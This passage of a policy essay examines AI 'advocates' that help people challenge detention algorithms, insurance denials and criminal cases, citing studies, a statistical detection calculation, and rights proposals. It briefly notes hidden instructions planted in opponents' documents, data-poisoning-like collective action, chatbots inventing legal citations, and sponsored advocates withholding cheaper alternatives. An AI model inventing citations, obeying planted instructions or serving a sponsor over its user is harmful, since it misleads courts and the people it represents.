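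Another approach is "algorithmic collective action". *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) models groups whose members alter their own data so that a classifier learns to associate the alteration with an outcome they want. *Sync or Sink* (2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) also deal with several groups acting at once. The technique is close to data poisoning, although the people using it are trying to protect themselves. It would not have worked against ICE's detention tool, because officials wrote the tool's rules by hand. In medicine, patients who altered their data could endanger their own treatment. A collective advocate that compares accurate records avoids both problems.

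### Appeals against insurance denials

Software that writes appeals to health insurers is the closest thing to a personal advocate in wide use. Claimable, founded in 2024, charges about $50 per appeal. Its co-founder Warris Bokhari told TIME (2026) that its success rate was 80%, while WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* gives a company figure of 75%.

Independent figures on appeals don't separate out those written by AI. *Many denied health insurance claims are overturned* summarises a study of 51,394 New York cases that reached outside reviewers, who overturned 46.7% of the denials. Healthcare Dive reports that the rate rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025. *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026) describes a second KFF analysis, which covers prior authorisation, where the insurer decides before treatment whether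 to pay.

| Type of appeal | Denials overturned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| To HealthCare.gov insurers, after treatment, 2024 | 34% | KFF |
| To marketplace insurers, prior authorisation, 2025 | 43% | KFF, second analysis |
| To outside reviewers in New York, 2019 to 2025 | 46.7% | New York study |
| By Medicare Advantage patients | More than 80% | KFF, cited by Healthcare Dive |
| Through Claimable | 75% or 80% | The company |

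Claimable's rate is higher than most of these, but it handles only certain conditions, and appeal results depend heavily on the type of case. In New York, reviewers overturned more than 78% of denials for home healthcare. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* found that appeals over a popular class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs rarely succeeded at independent review. To measure what the software adds, researchers would have to give it to a random half of patients with similar denials. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evidence on how well AI works in insurance "remains scarce".

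A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. One of the New York researchers acknowledged that patients may supply new information when they appeal, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. An advocate could still help in such cases by finding the missing document.

*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested whether six models, given South Korea's written rules on cancer drugs, could tell which patients qualified. The models were right in 78% to 89% of cases overall, but when the file lacked the information needed to decide, they recognised this only 45% to 70% of the time. An AI advocate with that weakness could encourage people to make hopeless appeals or to give up on good ones.

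In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three models reproduced diagnoses and doses almost perfectly, but differed most in how well they anticipated an insurer's reasons for refusing. A collective advocate could learn those reasons from its members' earlier cases. In *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026), a prototype chose every required step when it analysed 100 claims. This shows that it followed its procedure, but not that patients would win.

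Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, comes closest to being a collective advocate. It writes appeals against insurance denials for free and sends copies to state regulators to alert them to patterns, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. A regulator who receives 200 similar appeals against one insurer can see a pattern that patients can't see from their own cases.

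### AI for public defenders

Public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer, and some in Louisiana have as many as 1,000 clients. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people with experience of this work, 59% of whom had never used AI professionally. The interviewees worried about cost, confidentiality and poor results, and saw the most promise in software that searches recordings and other evidence.

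JusticeText sells such software. Its users save nearly half their time, according to Sonday's article for Thomson Reuters, which gives no independent measurement. JusticeText's *Closing the technology gap in our justice system* describes a Connecticut defender who used it on eight hours of body-camera footage and won an acquittal. This kind of tool could expose some deliberate abuse, since a defender with hundreds of clients can't watch every video. In Los Angeles, body-camera videos contradicted cards on which officers had recorded people as gang members.

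AI tools have done less well at legal research. In New Jersey, experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a general AI tool that had access to some relevant briefs. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* that 66% of the answers had problems, including invented citations and missing legal nuance. The public defender's office and the researchers then built an AI search tool that finds passages in the office's own past briefs. It summarizes them briefly but does not write new arguments or citations. Defenders rated about two-thirds of the passages they checked as relevant.

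The search tool is much safer than one that can invent citations, because an irrelevant passage wastes a few seconds, while an invented citation can damage a client's case. But it may still miss the argument a client needs. On a public version of the task, the best of eight search models returned only 37% of the relevant paragraphs in its first five results, before the researchers trained models specifically for the task.

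### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients can already get a second opinion from a general chatbot. AI now diagnoses well when researchers give it all the facts. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that one system correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) adds that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options.

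Patients don't necessarily get the same benefit. In an Oxford study published in *Nature Medicine*, ordinary people who used chatbots to understand their symptoms did no better than those who didn't, according to Hi-News.ru's *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026). The article attributes this to how people talked to the chatbots, not to gaps in the models' medical knowledge. An AI advocate that read the medical file directly might avoid part of this problem.

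A chatbot's pleasant manner is also a poor guide to the quality of its answers. In *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, replies that people rated as more empathetic were sometimes further from the scientific consensus and potentially more harmful. Patients may be partly aware of this, since participants in a small interview study, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, checked the chatbot's answers against their doctors' explanations. But Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that we know "next to nothing" about patients who use these tools in their care.

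If someone has edited a tumour out of a scan, a chatbot that examines it will probably miss the tampering, as would a second radiologist. But a patient who tells the chatbot about weight loss and a bloody cough may learn that a clear scan doesn't rule out cancer, and ask for another scan.

### What a group can see

Suppose an agency changes its tool and the share of people it releases falls from 10% to 5%, about the drop that followed ICE's 2017 software change. A person who stays in detention sees nothing odd, because nine out of ten people were already kept in detention before the change.

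A collective advocate could compare cases from before and after the change. The number of cases it needs in each period is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

Here a is the old release rate (0.10), b is the new one (0.05) and p is their average (0.075). The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The two terms in the brackets are 0.730 and 0.312. The square of their sum is about 1.086, and dividing by 0.0025 gives 435 cases before the change and 435 after. The advocate would expect about 44 releases in the first group and 22 in the second.

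A lawyer with 100 clients in each period would have only about a one in four chance of noticing the fall. If ICE assesses 350,000 people a year and 1% of them use the advocate, the advocate would collect 435 new cases in about six weeks. Larger changes can be detected with fewer cases. Detecting a fall from 16% to 2%, similar to the one between the New York office's averages before and after June 2017, would take about 65 cases in each period.

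These numbers hold only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If the agency has started arresting people with longer criminal records, the release rate may fall for a legitimate reason, so the advocate also needs facts about each case. People who use an advocate may also differ from those who don't. An advocate that tests 20 offices every month will raise one false alarm a month on average, even if nothing changes. A significant result therefore justifies asking the agency questions, but doesn't show that anyone acted in bad faith.

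Access to the tool's recommendations would make detection much easier. In early 2017, ICE's tool recommended release for 148 of the 155 people in New York whom it rated low on both risks. If nothing had changed, the chance that three such people in a row would not get that recommendation would have been about one in 11,000. Three such files could therefore have raised a strong suspicion within days, but ICE kept the tool's output secret from detainees and their lawyers.

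### What a group can't see

Pooled statistics can't reveal that someone has reversed one person's result. One reversal among 435 cases changes the release rate by about 0.2 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.4 points.

A personal advocate investigating a single case needs the record the system used and the version of the model running at the time, which is one reason for operators to keep dated copies. It can compare the record with original court papers or medical files, which may expose a false entry. It can then have the operator or an independent expert rerun the model on the record. If the score differs from the original, someone may have changed the record, the model or the reported result. A matching score doesn't rule out dishonesty, because the supplier may have picked that model for the result it gave.

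An advocate can sometimes use other people's cases too. A scoring sheet that uses ten facts must give the same score to two people who share all ten. If one gets a 4 and the other an 8 under the same version, those two cases are enough to show that something is wrong. This works less well on a model that uses hundreds of facts, because the advocate will rarely find two people who match on all of them.

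### Access and quality

Advocates may not get the data they need, because insurers disclose little about their use of AI. Fewer than a quarter tell doctors and hospitals when they have used it, according to Mello and colleagues. But most Americans facing a denial can already request their claim file, which may include internal notes and recordings of phone calls, according to ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim*. Some patients found notes linking their denials to cost-cutting programmes, and others found recordings of staff introducing errors.

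Courts can order companies to hand over records that an ordinary request can't obtain. Zachary (2026) reports in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* that in March 2026 a federal judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, an algorithm used in connection with care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. But a lawsuit usually takes too long to help someone who needs care now. European rights to an explanation may be quicker to use.

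AI advocates could also widen the gap between rich and poor. In a study by Cheong and colleagues, one lawyer who takes public defence cases reported having only a free legal database from the state bar. A prosecutor's office or an insurer can usually afford better software than the person on the other side. Free services such as Counterforce narrow the gap, and Kapoor and colleagues propose public funding for computing power and independent models. Even a modest advocate may be much better than none for someone who would otherwise not appeal, provided it doesn't invent facts.

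### Who controls the advocate

An AI advocate is itself a target, because it holds information an opponent would like to see and has to read documents the other side wrote, which may contain hidden instructions. Cozier (2026), in *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, proposes that defender offices run AI on their own closed systems to protect lawyer-client confidentiality. This keeps the data away from outside companies, but a small office may be worse than a large company at defending its computers, and hidden instructions would still reach the model.

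An advocate could also serve someone other than the patient. PYMNTS reports that Claimable has been negotiating deals with drugmakers and hospital systems. A patient and a drugmaker both want the insurer to pay for the drug, but their interests diverge if a cheaper or safer drug would do. A company that the drugmaker pays to run the advocate has a reason to keep it from mentioning the alternative. Practice Fusion's opioid alert showed how a sponsor can influence advice without the doctor or patient knowing. Patients would at least need to know who pays for their advocate, and a ban on payment from interested companies would protect them better than disclosure.

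Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how to make an AI agent reliably loyal to its user, and that a company may start with a loyal product and later change it. They suggest credentials that certify an agent's duty to its user, and open models that don't depend on one company's strategy. An outside body could also test advocates on invented cases for which the body already knows the right advice.

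### Too many appeals

If AI led patients to appeal 10% of denials, HealthCare.gov insurers would receive about 8.5 million appeals a year, 32 times as many as in 2024. The law professor Jennifer Oliva warned in PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* that insurers would respond by using more AI themselves. Mello and colleagues also warn that software for predicting which appeals will succeed learns from the insurer's past behaviour, so if an insurer has often refused valid appeals, the software's predictions could discourage people from making more.

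Cheong and colleagues report that one tracker had counted 1,345 incidents of invented citations in court filings by April 2026, 803 of them by people without lawyers. One judge complained that invented citations had required the court to "spend excessive time". Judges and opposing lawyers have to check every citation, even though the person who filed them may have spent only minutes with a chatbot.

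Advocates could reduce this burden by checking each citation against a legal database before filing. A collective advocate could also bring 400 identical complaints as one case. But some of the extra work would be justified. Insurers on HealthCare.gov reversed about a third of the denials that patients appealed, and there may be many more bad decisions among the denials that nobody appealed. Oliva would prefer that insurers deny fewer claims.

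### Governments that forbid advocates

The governments most likely to abuse these systems are also the most likely to ban tools for challenging them. Kapoor and colleagues note that Chinese models, which are among the best available to download, must comply with Communist Party rules. People can get around such censorship for now, but that may change. A model on someone's own computer is hard for a government to switch off, but it can still be dangerous to own, as WhatsApp was in Xinjiang.

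An advocate also needs an institution that will respond to it. The people the Xinjiang platform flagged had no judge to appeal to, so a personal advocate would have been almost useless to them. A collective advocate outside the country could do more, for instance by sorting leaked files and matching names with the testimony of relatives abroad. Journalists and human rights groups already document abuse this way, but their work rarely frees anyone.

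Democracies restrict AI in court as well. Cheong and colleagues report that US judges have issued more than 100 orders on its use, some of which ban AI-generated filings. Judges have good reason to reject invented citations, but a total ban does the most harm to people without lawyers. Requiring someone to verify and sign each filing would deal with invented citations too.

### Privacy and liability

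A collective advocate for immigrants would hold a list of people whom the government wants to deport. Hackers might steal it, or a court might order the advocate to hand it over. Cheong and colleagues warn that material stored by an AI company may lose the protection of lawyer-client confidentiality. The advocate can reduce the risk by collecting less. The detention comparison needs only a date, an outcome and a few facts about each case, so members could keep their names and full files on their own devices. In a small town, however, a rare illness or an unusual charge may still identify someone.

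It is also unclear who should pay when an advocate gives bad advice. A patient who misses a deadline because a chatbot misread a letter may lose the right to appeal. Lawyers have to verify AI output and can face sanctions for what they file, but people who represent themselves have no professional to hold responsible. Kapoor and colleagues propose that each agent carry an identifier linking it to a person or company accountable for its actions. An injured user would then know whom to pursue, but the law would still have to set the standard the advocate should meet. One option is to make the provider responsible for avoidable mistakes, such as invented rules and missed deadlines, and a human professional responsible for judgments about treatment or legal strategy.

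### What rights an advocate would need

Whitt proposes two new rights. A "right to delegate" would let people authorise a trusted third party to handle important decisions about their online interactions, and a "right to query" would let their AI question and challenge an institution's AI. In hospitals, courts and detention centres, the right to delegate would have to let an AI advocate request files and submit challenges as a human representative can. What defendants tell the advocate would also need to be as confidential as what they tell a lawyer.

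To check one decision, the advocate would need at least the following information.

- The complete record that the system used, with a log of who changed it and when.
- The score, the recommendation and the rule that connected them.
- The version of the model and settings in use at the time, and a way to have someone independent rerun them.
- The name of the person who approved the decision and any reasons they gave for it.

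A collective advocate would need less information about each person and more about the system. It could detect many changes if it had a record of every case, without names, showing the date, risk rating, recommendation and outcome, and notice whenever the operator changed the model or its rules. Mello and colleagues want regulators to make insurers disclose which AI tools they used, how they applied them and what resulted. A group that finds a suspicious pattern also needs standing to bring a case on its members' behalf, because each member alone may have too little evidence.

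A right to data can go largely unused if nobody enforces it. The Affordable Care Act, passed in 2010, requires most US health plans to report denials. KFF found that the government still publishes this data only for plans sold through HealthCare.gov, and that the figures don't show which services insurers denied.

Deadlines for releasing data matter as much as the data itself. An insurer should normally provide a claim file within 30 days, according to ProPublica. That may be soon enough for a billing dispute, but a person in detention needs their file before the first hearing, and a patient whose scan may have been altered needs theirs before treatment begins.
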